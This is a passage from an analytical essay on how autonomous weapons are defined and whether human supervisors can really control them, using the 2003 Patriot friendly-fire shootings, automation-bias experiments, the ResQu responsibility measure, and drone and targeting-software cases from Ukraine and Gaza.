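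The approach also identifies a source of unpredictability that supervision categories miss. Engineers can freeze a system's learning before deployment or let it continue in the field. A system that continues to learn keeps changing, so the weapon in use is no longer the one they tested. This matters in law because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, from which the campaign group takes its name, requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. Two drone guns could have the same operator and the same override button, but only the one with frozen software would still match the version that was reviewed.

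Freezing a weapon's software does not make its behavior fully predictable. Boulanin and Verbruggen explain that people can observe a deep neural network's inputs and outputs but have trouble understanding what it has learned. The network may therefore react unexpectedly to data unlike its training data. A definition based only on whether a weapon learns in the field would miss this problem.

Taddeo and Blanchard see another advantage in separating autonomy from control. How much a machine can do by itself is a technical question, but deciding how much control people should keep is largely moral and political. If states keep the two apart, none can refuse to discuss control on the grounds that fully autonomous weapons do not exist yet. Taddeo and Blanchard cite Russia as a state that has used this argument.

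### Objections to technical definitions

UNIDIR objected that autonomy is a characteristic rather than a thing, and that engineers could add it to any weapon or any part of one. A drone might navigate by itself but leave the attack to a person, or have manual, automatic and autonomous modes. The same laser can shoot down incoming drones or fire at other targets, depending only on its instructions. An uncrewed supply convoy with a gun for self-defence has the sensors, software and firepower of an autonomous weapon, but its designers did not primarily intend it as one. In a swarm, each drone may be too simple to count as autonomous even if the drones together choose what to attack. These cases weaken the claim that inspectors could apply a technical definition, because the same hardware may or may not meet it.

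Technical definitions can also become outdated quickly, especially if they name a particular technology. If a treaty described today's most advanced systems, states would have to review it constantly, and new weapons could fall outside the definition between reviews. UNIDIR added that some treaty bodies were already short of money, and worried that many governments do not feel technically fluent enough to take part in such a discussion. Taddeo and Blanchard's definition uses internal states and transition rules, which are general enough to outlast several generations of software but do not make the talks easier for diplomats to follow.

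Lundgren and Wood call definitions with extra requirements of this kind "demanding" and propose three tests of neutrality for any basic definition. It should not prejudge later debates, rule out the existence of the weapons it describes, or tie them to one use. The old British definition fails the second test, as does the French definition of 2016, which stated that lethal autonomous weapons "do not currently exist". Taddeo and Blanchard agree with their critics on this point, as they also objected that a ban based on such a definition would not cover weapons already in development.

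Lundgren and Wood's main objection to Taddeo and Blanchard concerns the first test. Nobody can show in an Article 36 review that a weapon will be lawful if it may rewrite its own program afterwards. Additional Protocol I also prohibits attacks with weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit, and an unpredictable weapon might fall into both categories. If the definition of an autonomous weapon includes self-modification, then the definition alone makes every autonomous weapon illegal and a complete ban the only reasonable policy.

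This argument is strong against China's criteria, which require learning, but weaker against Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, which makes learning optional. Lundgren and Wood reply, in effect, that the ability to change internal states, which the definition does require, is enough to make a weapon illegal. That seems wrong, since ordinary software changes state all the time. For decades, navies have used missile-defence computers that change state whenever they update the track of an incoming missile.

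Taddeo and Blanchard did give some grounds for the stricter reading. They gave the weights of a neural network, which change when it learns, as an example of an internal state. At one point they also wrote as though the ability to change transition rules were part of the definition. Lundgren and Wood add that Taddeo and Blanchard's later criticisms of AWS assume weapons that learn continuously. Taddeo and Blanchard do not seem to have published a reply to the critique, which is dated 3 November 2026.

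Some of the other objections are easier to accept. The definition requires kinetic force, so it leaves out systems that jam radios or attack computer networks. It also depends on the purpose of deployment, so a missile-armed autonomous drone would not qualify as an autonomous weapon during a reconnaissance flight but would become one if its commanders switched it to strike mode halfway through. The objection to the word "agent" is less convincing. Lundgren and Wood take the word to imply moral responsibility, which no existing machine has, but Taddeo and Blanchard were using it as computer scientists do.

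### Critical functions

The Red Cross defines autonomous weapons by their tasks rather than by the machine's abilities. A weapon qualifies if it is autonomous in the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets, whether it follows a few fixed rules or learns from experience. Autonomy in navigation or refuelling is not enough. An old missile-defence gun and a new AI-guided drone can therefore both be autonomous weapons.

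Taddeo and Blanchard quote the ICRC as wanting a broad definition that included some existing weapons, so that states could study what makes them acceptable and which new developments raise concerns. Calling a weapon autonomous does not imply that it is unlawful. UNIDIR considered the approach simple enough for broad agreement. The definition should also become outdated more slowly than a technical description because it does not depend on any particular technology.

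Its weak point is the word "select". UNIDIR pointed out that the ICRC's explanation of the word is partly circular, because it includes "selecting". The word can also mean either a person deciding, before launch, which kinds of object the weapon may attack, or the machine later picking one object from those in front of it. If only the first counts, hardly any weapon selects its own targets, but if the second counts, many do, including sensor-fused munitions. The second sense fits the purpose of the definition better, because it covers the weapons that critics such as Article 36 worry about.

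Task-based definitions can also include too much. Switzerland's definition covers weapons that carry out "tasks governed by IHL in partial or full replacement of a human". Suppose a program in a weapon system estimates the civilian harm from a strike and an officer then decides whether to fire. The program has taken over part of a proportionality assessment, so the system might count as autonomous even though a person makes the final decision. UNIDIR warned that almost all current weapon systems could qualify on this reading, because most use software for some task that people once did.

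### SIPRI's survey of 2017

SIPRI used the same approach to find out how much autonomy existing weapons had. Boulanin and Verbruggen thought calling a whole system autonomous was "imprecise, if not meaningless", and recorded what each system could do by itself in five areas: mobility, targeting, intelligence, working with other systems and monitoring its own condition. By April 2017 their dataset contained 381 military systems, of which 175 were armed and 195 were unarmed. It was unclear whether the other 11 were armed.

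Mobility was the most common use of autonomy, with 277 systems able to direct some of their own movement. Autonomy supported at least part of the targeting process in 154 systems, which Boulanin and Verbruggen divided as follows:

| What the system did | Number |
|---|---|
| Advised a human operator, who decided whether to attack | 50 |
| Could attack without an operator's direct involvement | 49 |
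| Advised an operator, but might also have been able to attack by itself | 31 |
| Found targets for others (23 unarmed systems and 1 whose status was unclear) | 24 |

Most of the 49 were defensive. Only four loitering munitions in service, all Israeli, could find, track and attack targets without help after launch.

The software behind these weapons was simple. It typically recognised tanks by their shape and height, missiles by their speed or radio emissions, and submarines by their sound. It compared sensor data with a stored library and could not learn new targets once deployed. The dataset therefore contained 49 autonomous weapons, and possibly up to 80, under the task-based approach, but none under China's fifth criterion or the British test of understanding a commander's intent.

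These figures date from 2017, when machine learning for target recognition was still experimental. Russia has since deployed the V2U. The survey was also incomplete, because it concentrated on the largest arms-producing countries and excluded sensor-fused munitions, cruise missiles and torpedoes.

### The American definition and a modular alternative

Experts disagree on which approach the American definition in Directive 3000.09 follows. Boulanin and Verbruggen classify it under human–machine relations, alongside Human Rights Watch's categories. Lundgren and Wood group it with the Red Cross's definition as part of a "standard view", which the definition agreed in Geneva in 2026 largely follows. UNIDIR thought it looked task-based but differed from the Red Cross's definition because it depends on who decides to attack a given target, not on which functions the weapon has. All three readings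 are defensible because the definition combines tasks with the operator's role.

The choice can affect how a weapon is classified. When a crew fires a homing missile at a tank formation they have selected, the Pentagon treats the missile as semi-autonomous. Under the Red Cross's definition it might be autonomous, since it detects, tracks and attacks a particular tank by itself.

Lundgren and Wood consider the standard view clear but too broad to be useful for most purposes. Read literally, it could cover attack dogs, human soldiers, and a chatbot that picks people online and sends them propaganda. It could also exclude an autonomous weapon that is temporarily broken, because it cannot select or engage anything. Their base definition fixes some of these problems by covering machine-based weapon systems that, if working properly, can identify, select and engage targets after activation without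 human input at the time.

Users then add modules to suit their purpose. One covers the weapon's level of autonomy, including whether it can learn or modify its own programming. Another covers the functions it performs by itself, based on the military division of an attack into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. Others cover whether its designers meant it to be lethal, whether it targets people or objects, and whether it can move or operate in a swarm. For example, a navy could use the modules to write rules for stationary weapons that track and engage incoming missiles. States that wanted to ban weapons that learn in use could add that property without claiming that every autonomous weapon has it. Lundgren and Wood think such weapons would be worth banning in advance.

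The scheme keeps the description of weapons separate from the decision to regulate them, as UNIDIR recommended in 2017. But the first module refers to autonomy "of level n", and whoever uses it has to supply a scale. Any rule that depends on that module therefore still requires a way to measure levels of autonomy. Governments that disagree about the definition would probably also disagree about which modules a treaty should contain.

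### Three weapons under three approaches

A landmine, the Phalanx ship-defence gun and the Harpy show how the approaches differ. The table covers the Phalanx in its automatic mode and the original model of the Harpy.

| Weapon | Human-centric | System-centric | Task-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Out of the loop | Automatic, so not autonomous | Disputed |
| Phalanx | On the loop | Not autonomous by the British or Chinese criteria; probably autonomous for Taddeo and Blanchard | Autonomous |
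| Harpy | Out of the loop | Not autonomous by the British or Chinese criteria; probably autonomous for Taddeo and Blanchard | Autonomous |

Once a mine is laid, nobody approves the explosion or can call it off, so its user is out of the loop by the default test. A system-centric definition excludes mines because they only react to weight. Under a task-based definition, the answer depends on whether reacting to a footstep counts as selecting a target. Lundgren and Wood include landmines under the standard view, whereas UNIDIR stressed that a mine does not "decide" whether to detonate. Oddly, a mine arguably has four of the five characteristics in China's criteria, since it is lethal, works without human intervention, usually cannot be stopped and explodes under anyone heavy enough. It lacks only the ability to learn.

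The Phalanx detects an object by radar and checks whether it is approaching, whether its path would hit the ship and how fast it is moving. If the results fall within set limits, the gun fires unless a supervisor stops it. The human-centric approach emphasises that supervisor, whereas the task-based approach counts the gun as autonomous because it identifies and attacks targets by itself.

System-centric definitions give different results for the Phalanx. It fails the British criterion because it cannot understand a commander's intent, and the Chinese one because it does not learn. However, Taddeo and Blanchard's example of an AWS without adaptive abilities closely resembles the Phalanx, with a sensor that detects an incoming object and triggers fire to destroy it. This example is hard to reconcile with their own rule that a machine which merely reacts to a trigger is automatic, so the table's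 entry for their definition is "probably".

The human-centric and task-based approaches classify the Harpy the same way. After launch it flies to a set area, searches for radar emissions and dives onto a source without operator involvement. Later models, such as the Harop, also have a mode with a human in the loop, and using it would change their category in the first column. Definitions based on the machine's abilities again differ. The Harpy pursues a goal and moves from flying to searching to attacking by itself, which should meet Taddeo and Blanchard's definition. But it follows rules that its programmers wrote in advance, so a government using the old British definition could have bought Harpys without counting them as autonomous weapons.

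## Whether a human supervisor can exercise control

The Phalanx counts as an on-the-loop weapon because a supervisor can stop it from firing. But she controls what the gun does only if she also has time to judge the target and information that could lead her to disagree with the software. Accidents and experiments suggest that supervisors often lack either the time or the information.

### A time budget for the operator

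The time available before an approaching object arrives is roughly the distance at which sensors detect it divided by its closing speed. The operator spends part of that time noticing the alert, understanding it and acting on it. The rest is her margin:

margin = detection range ÷ closing speed − (time to notice + time to understand + time to act)

The numbers in this example are only illustrative. The drone gun's radar detects a drone 2,000 metres away, closing at 40 metres per second, so it will arrive in 50 seconds. The operator needs 5 seconds to notice the alert, 15 to work out what the object is and whether she may shoot it, and 5 to act. That leaves 25 seconds, perhaps enough to call a colleague and ask whether a friendly drone is due. If the object is instead a missile closing at 250 metres per second, it arrives in 8 seconds, 17 seconds before she can finish. The radar would have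 to detect the missile at 6,250 metres for her to finish just as it arrived.

These calculations overestimate the time the operator has, because the gun has to hit the object before it arrives. If the gun must fire by the time the drone is 400 metres away, the operator loses another 10 seconds.

She may also be watching several guns. Suppose four of them each report a drone at the same moment, all 50 seconds away. She notices the alerts together in 5 seconds, but understanding and acting take her 20 seconds per drone, so she can deal with only two in the remaining 45 seconds. If she divides her attention equally, she has about 11 seconds for each drone and cannot finish judging any of them. If she is in the loop, any gun she hasn't reached holds its fire, and its drone gets through. If she is on the loop, that gun fires at an object nobody has examined, which weakens human control.

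The time a supervisor needs to understand a situation is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that supervisors cannot take the right action if they don't understand what a system is doing, and cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. Operators there took eight minutes to discover that a cooling valve had been left closed, because a repair tag hid its indicator light. They took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve had stuck open. Operators will usually need longer to work out that a display is wrong than to confirm that it is right, so they are likely to have the least time to spare when a correction matters most.

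A time budget can show that a human has too little time to supervise a weapon, but supervision can still fail when there is ample time. In 2003, an American missile crew had about a minute to decide and still shot down a friendly aircraft.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that defends against aircraft and missiles. Its operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode.

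*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the US Army came to rely on Patriot's automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many more objects can be mistaken for a missile, and when it entered service the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of an engagement. Hawley thinks the Army came out of the war too confident in it. By 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

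The first shooting happened over Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, heading straight for the battery. The crew's equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired. The target was a British Tornado returning to base from a mission over Iraq. The Patriot missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

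The operator was in the loop, since Scharre writes that the battery was in a mode that required human approval for each engagement. The phrase "operating autonomously" in the Ministry's summary refers to the crew's poor connection with battalion headquarters, not to the way the weapon fired.

Several failures led to the wrong symbol and the missing reply. The criteria in Patriot's computer were based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than the known Iraqi threat, and were broad enough to match the Tornado's descent. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery had also not loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

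The crew had little information to check the symbol against. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace picture. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and a crew that believes a missile is heading towards it has an obvious reason not to wait.

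After this shooting, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. According to Hawley, they apparently wanted a "second look" before any engagement.

The second shooting took place under this arrangement on 2 April, when Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. There are two accounts of how it happened. In Hawley's, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so his order caused them to fire. He either did not know this would happen or forgot it in the rush. The Patriot missiles' own seekers then searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found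 the F/A-18.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. In this version the radars had detected the aircraft itself. One battery mistook it for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake, as did a second battery seconds later. Each became more confident because of the others' reports, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

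The accounts differ on what was on the radar and on how supervision failed. In Hawley's account, the officer had the authority to prevent the shot but did not realise he was ordering it. In Central Command's account, three groups checked the target and treated their agreement as confirmation, although similar equipment may have misled them all in the same way. Adding more people would not help much in either case unless they understood which mode the system was in or had a separate source of information.

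### What the inquiries concluded

None of the inquiries blamed the shootings on operator carelessness alone. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports Central Command's finding that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but counted those rules among eight contributory factors, along with the crew's training and the computer's criteria. In the F/A-18 case, Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at the command post for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, and Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

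The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, considered Patriot's missile defence in the Iraq war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so. But two of its 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. The board criticised the IFF system, the poor sharing of information between air defence units and a "largely automatic" operating protocol. That protocol was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq Patriot engaged only nine missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

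Such a ratio makes an alarm much less trustworthy. Even if Patriot had mistaken only one flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have raised about ten false alarms during the war, slightly more than the number of real missiles. A crew that believed every alarm would have been wrong about half the time. The Army had trained its crews to trust the system without teaching them how few of the objects on their screens would be real missiles.

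The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of Patriot's main actions. Hawley is more doubtful about what people can do in this role. He writes that the Pentagon had for years required "positive human control" over such systems without clearly defining it, and that officials felt they had met the requirement with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". In his view, a system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever mode it is in. He is also no longer sure what adequate training would be, because people are so bad at monitoring a machine for long periods and then intervening well.

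Hawley accepts that the automatic mode is necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, because operators who insist on approving each shot may be overwhelmed.

Scharre makes the best case for keeping a human supervisor despite the shootings. He argues that people failed to prevent two mistakes but did prevent a long series of them. The conditions behind the Tornado shooting could easily have occurred again, and a Patriot that nobody could halt might have kept firing at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. This argument is convincing but limited, because the control he describes came from commanders and the Air Force. Commanders put launchers on standby after the first shooting, and the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire after the second. They acted between engagements, over hours or days, and only after people had died. Their actions show that people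 can stop a failing weapon from repeating its errors, but not that an operator can catch each error in time.

### Experiments on automation bias

The Patriot crews may have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This is hard to establish from an accident, because a crew with no better information might reasonably have believed the screen. Experiments can help because researchers know the right answers and can control the advice people receive.

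The largest relevant experiment is by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten more images. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and some or all of the aircraft's distinguishing features were obscured. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied who gave the advice, whether it was correct, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

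Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, their chance of switching depended on how familiar they were with the technology. Horowitz and Kahn estimated it at 19% for the least familiar people, a peak of 29% for those in between, and 22% for the most familiar. They interpreted this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

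The experiment measures reliance better than it measures bias, because it counts a switch the same whether the advice was right or wrong. People also had good reason to want help, since in the practice rounds they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5, little better than guessing between two answers. A person who is guessing can rationally defer to an adviser, at least until she has evidence that the adviser is no better.

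*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* gives clearer evidence of bias. In two experiments, people identified possible threats in simulated decisions about whether to kill, then heard a robot's opinion and could reverse their choice. The robot's opinions were random, so deferring to them could not help on average, but people still deferred, and their accuracy fell by about 20% in both experiments. They were less willing to reverse a judgment that someone was a civilian ally than a judgment that someone was an enemy. Bad advice may therefore be less likely to persuade people to kill than to persuade them not to, which offers some protection to civilians but less to a crew facing a real missile.

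It is uncertain how well these results apply to soldiers. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute because relatively junior personnel would identify aircraft and the task requires no special background. That is plausible for a new recruit but less so for a trained crew, whose drills, chain of command and possibly years of experience with one system could strengthen or weaken its trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes behavioural research on automation bias in military settings as limited. Its experiment addresses this by giving a target-identification task to cadets at the US Military Academy and to civilians of similar age and education, with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst.

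### Attention, training and design

People in these experiments knew that a decision was coming within seconds, whereas a Patriot operator may wait all day for one. After the 2003 shootings, the general in charge of Patriot training asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that nobody should expect people who monitor automated systems to stay vigilant for long periods. He bases this on his experience and earlier research into human performance, and did not measure how fast the attention of Patriot crews faded.

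Poor vigilance leaves an operator less time to act. The operator of the drone gun had a margin of 25 seconds because she noticed the alert within 5 seconds. If she needs 30 seconds to notice it after a quiet night, she has no margin left, even though the radar and the drone have not changed. Hawley adds that people who have been out of direct control also take longer to work out what is happening, so she would probably need more time for that too.

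Some evidence suggests that skill makes people less dependent on the machine. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people were about one percentage point less likely to switch their answer after AI advice for each additional correct answer they had given in the practice rounds. In the experiments with the robot, people whose first answer was right were more confident and less likely to reverse it. Training people to recognise targets without help might therefore protect them from bad advice.

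Teaching operators about AI may be less straightforward. Horowitz and Kahn found the most reliance among people with moderate familiarity with AI, so a short introductory course could make operators rely on the machine more. But they measured people's existing familiarity and did not assign anyone to a course, and people who know a lot about AI may differ from others in other ways that affect reliance.

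The way a system presents its advice also affects people's decisions. When Horowitz and Kahn described the AI as extensively tested, people were 1.7 percentage points more likely to switch than when it was described as still in training. The effect is small, but people could not tell from the description whether the advice in that round was correct. A designer could use such labels to make operators appropriately cautious about an unproven system, or could make them too trusting by exaggerating how well it had been tested.

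The Army changed its training after 2003, and Patriot trainees now practise cases like the two shootings and learn how to query the system's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system is sometimes wrong. But he reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He wanted longer training built around hard cases, because crews that only practise drills become as inflexible as the software they are meant to correct.

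The US Navy has long taken a more sceptical approach with Aegis, a ship-based system with similar automatic functions. Kahn and colleagues describe how several sailors take part in identifying each radar track and how a Navy manual warned them that the IFF might be malfunctioning. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, under great stress during a fight with Iranian ships, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The crew reported a military aircraft descending, although Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing. Accepting the system's output would have saved the passengers, so teaching operators to distrust automation is not enough by itself.

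*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines the Vincennes and Patriot cases and the shootdowns of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. It argues that automation has turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors. The Vincennes case fits this argument poorly because the crew was heavily involved, but it shows how badly a crew can misread the information in front of it.

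Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at a missile warning centre in September 1983, did correct his system. The computer reported that five American missiles were on their way. Scharre recounts that Petrov thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as launches. Petrov had an advantage over the Tornado crew because he could check the computer's report against what he knew about how the United States would probably start a nuclear war.

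### Measuring the operator's influence

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018), industrial engineers at Tel Aviv University, propose a way to measure a person's causal responsibility when she works with an automated system. Causal responsibility is her actual contribution to outcomes, as distinct from her duties or legal liability. The measure is based on how uncertain the outcome remains once the automation's output is known. It ranges from no responsibility, when the output determines the outcome, to full responsibility, when the output gives no information about it.

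For a weapon that classifies each object and leaves the final decision to an operator, the measure is:

responsibility = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Here Y is the automation's classification and Z is the outcome, attack or no attack. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has 0. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone sees the classification, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The general version of the formula replaces Y with everything the automation senses, infers and selects.

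Suppose the automation recommends an attack in half of all cases, and the operator departs from its recommendation 5% of the time, equally often when it says yes and when it says no. Attacks then still happen in half of all cases, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, there is a 95% chance that the operator follows it and a 5% chance that she does not. The remaining uncertainty is:

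H(Z | Y) = −(0.05 × log₂ 0.05 + 0.95 × log₂ 0.95) ≈ 0.216 + 0.070 ≈ 0.29 bits

Her responsibility is therefore about 0.29. The same calculation for other operators gives these results:

| How often the operator departs from the recommendation | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% of the time | 0.08 |
| 5% of the time | 0.29 |
| 50% of the time (choosing at random) | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

The score of 0.29 is a share of uncertainty, not the share of outcomes that the operator determines. She changes only 5% of the outcomes, but rare departures add a disproportionate amount of uncertainty.

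The last two rows show the measure's limits. It captures an operator's influence but not the quality of her decisions, so an operator who tosses a coin gets the highest possible score, although no one would want her in charge of a weapon. It also misses some kinds of influence. Few real operators would reverse every recommendation, but one who did would change every outcome and still score 0, because the formula detects only influence that makes outcomes less predictable from the automation's output.

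Douer and Meyer also calculated the responsibility score of an ideally rational operator. In their model, the operator and the automation each observe a different property of an object, such as its appearance and its radio emissions. The operator knows how well the automation can tell targets from other objects, and she combines its classification with her own observation. If the automation is more than twice as good as she is at identifying targets, her score falls below 20%, and if it is more than three times as good, her score is close to 0. If the two are equally good, she scores between 40% and 60% when both are accurate and between 60% and 80% when both are poor.

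A low score therefore does not prove automation bias, since the operator in the model makes no errors of trust and defers because the automation is better. For this reason, Douer and Meyer call simple demands for a human in the loop potentially "misleading and futile". As automation improves, a rational operator will have less effect on the outcome but may still take the blame when something goes wrong. Douer and Meyer think governments will have to choose between letting such systems work without an operator and limiting how far they develop them, because otherwise operators may be kept in the loop only to satisfy a regulation.

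This conclusion depends on the automation being good at the whole task. The model gives the operator and the automation the same two categories, targets and everything else, and in its basic version the same measure of how bad each mistake would be. Petrov's knowledge of American strategy was information that the computer did not have, rather than a better reading of the satellite data, and in the model such independent knowledge gives a person influence. When Douer and Meyer let the operator weigh mistakes very differently from the system's designers, her score rose from under 10% to between 40% and 50%, even though the automation was three times as good as she was. An operator who cares much more than the designers about sparing civilians could therefore keep considerable influence over a technically superior machine.

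Douer and Meyer also found that operators in the loop and on the loop can have the same score. In their model, the operator always reaches a decision, and the only difference is whether she must press a button to attack or to abort. This supports the view that the boundary between the two categories matters less than people think, but only when the operator has plenty of time, because the model does not account for time.

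When time is short, being on the loop and being in the loop affect the operator's score differently, and the score becomes harder to interpret. The operator with four guns can examine only two drones. If she is on the loop, the other two guns follow the software's recommendation, which lowers her score. If she is in the loop, they hold fire despite the recommendation, and the formula counts this as a departure. Her score could then rise because she was too busy to decide. To find out whether her departures reflected judgment, an investigator would also need to know which drones she had examined and what they turned out to be.

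## What supervision categories leave out

The supervision categories assume that one person supervises one weapon at one decisive moment, which is often untrue in current wars. They can therefore misclassify a weapon even when its operator is alert, well trained and unaffected by automation bias, and has all the time she needs.

### When the radio link drops

Many drones in Ukraine begin an attack under a pilot's control and finish it on their own. The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал, in *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), reports an explanation by Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with an unmanned systems regiment. The operator finds and marks a target through the drone's camera. Software on board then tracks the target and corrects the drone's course until impact, even if Russian jamming has cut the video and the controls. The link can also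 fail without jamming. Operators control the Hornet strike drone through a Starlink satellite terminal, and the signal may disappear when the drone dives steeply.

If the categories are defined by what happens when the operator does nothing, such a drone can pass through all three in one flight. The drone does not attack until she marks a target, so she starts in the loop. Once it has locked on, it attacks unless she calls it off (assuming its designers gave her a way to do so), which puts her on the loop. When the link fails, nobody can call it off and she is out of the loop.

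The last two changes can happen within seconds. *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026), an article on the Czech news site První zprávy, describes how Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a defence technology cluster, tested such guidance. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 metres away and hit it without further help from the pilot. Products from six of the seven manufacturers passed. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds.

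A defender of the categories can answer that they apply to the attack on a particular target, not to each second of the flight. The operator chose the tank, so she was in the loop for this attack, just as a crew is when it fires a homing missile it cannot recall. An artillery shell can stay in the air for longer than 18 seconds, and nobody calls artillery autonomous just because the gunners cannot recall the shell.

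This answer works as long as the drone stays locked on to the target the operator approved. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned aside at the last moment and struck a pile of debris that nobody had chosen as a target. If the software loses one vehicle and picks up another after the drone loses its link to the operator, the operator's approval no longer covers what the drone hits, and its supervision category has changed in flight.

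People can also change a weapon's supervision category deliberately. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts one drone developer's claim that ten Ukrainian drones, switched to a "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, cut their own communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the claim. The evidence for a later test is better. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) quotes Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that a drone which chooses its own targets without a radio connection had carried out test strikes in occupied Crimea but was not in mass production.

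It is hard to say how often a drone finishes an attack after losing its link. According to Zhluktenko, a considerable share of modern Ukrainian drones can lock on to a target. Brave1 reported in September 2026 that successful hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. Neither figure measures how many strikes were completed after the link failed, because the software can also steer while the pilot is connected. Some drones are controlled through a fibre-optic cable instead of a radio link, so jammers cannot affect the connection. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these make up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth.

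Weapons that can finish an attack without an operator are nevertheless common on both sides. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, describes drones and missiles that keep guiding themselves after losing contact with an operator. Weapons that choose their own targets are still largely experimental. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, states that until that summer Russia and Ukraine had used machine vision at scale only after an operator picked the target.

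### When software draws up the list

UNIDIR distinguishes autonomy "in motion", found in machines that act on their surroundings, from autonomy "at rest", found in software such as decision aids. Software at rest may select sets of targets, calculate whether civilian harm would be proportionate or simulate possible courses of action, but it is not directly connected to a munition. An officer who approves each resulting strike is in the loop, however much of the choice the software made before she saw it.

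Israel's war in Gaza is the best-known case. In November 2023, the Israeli military described on its website a system called Habsora ("the Gospel"), which uses automatic tools to produce targets quickly. The software gives an intelligence analyst a recommendation, and the stated goal was for that recommendation to match the analyst's own identification completely. A complete match could mean either that the software has become as good as the analysts or that the analysts have stopped disagreeing with it.

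The more serious allegations concern another system, Lavender. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to these sources, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. The sources also said the army knew that about one name in ten was wrong.

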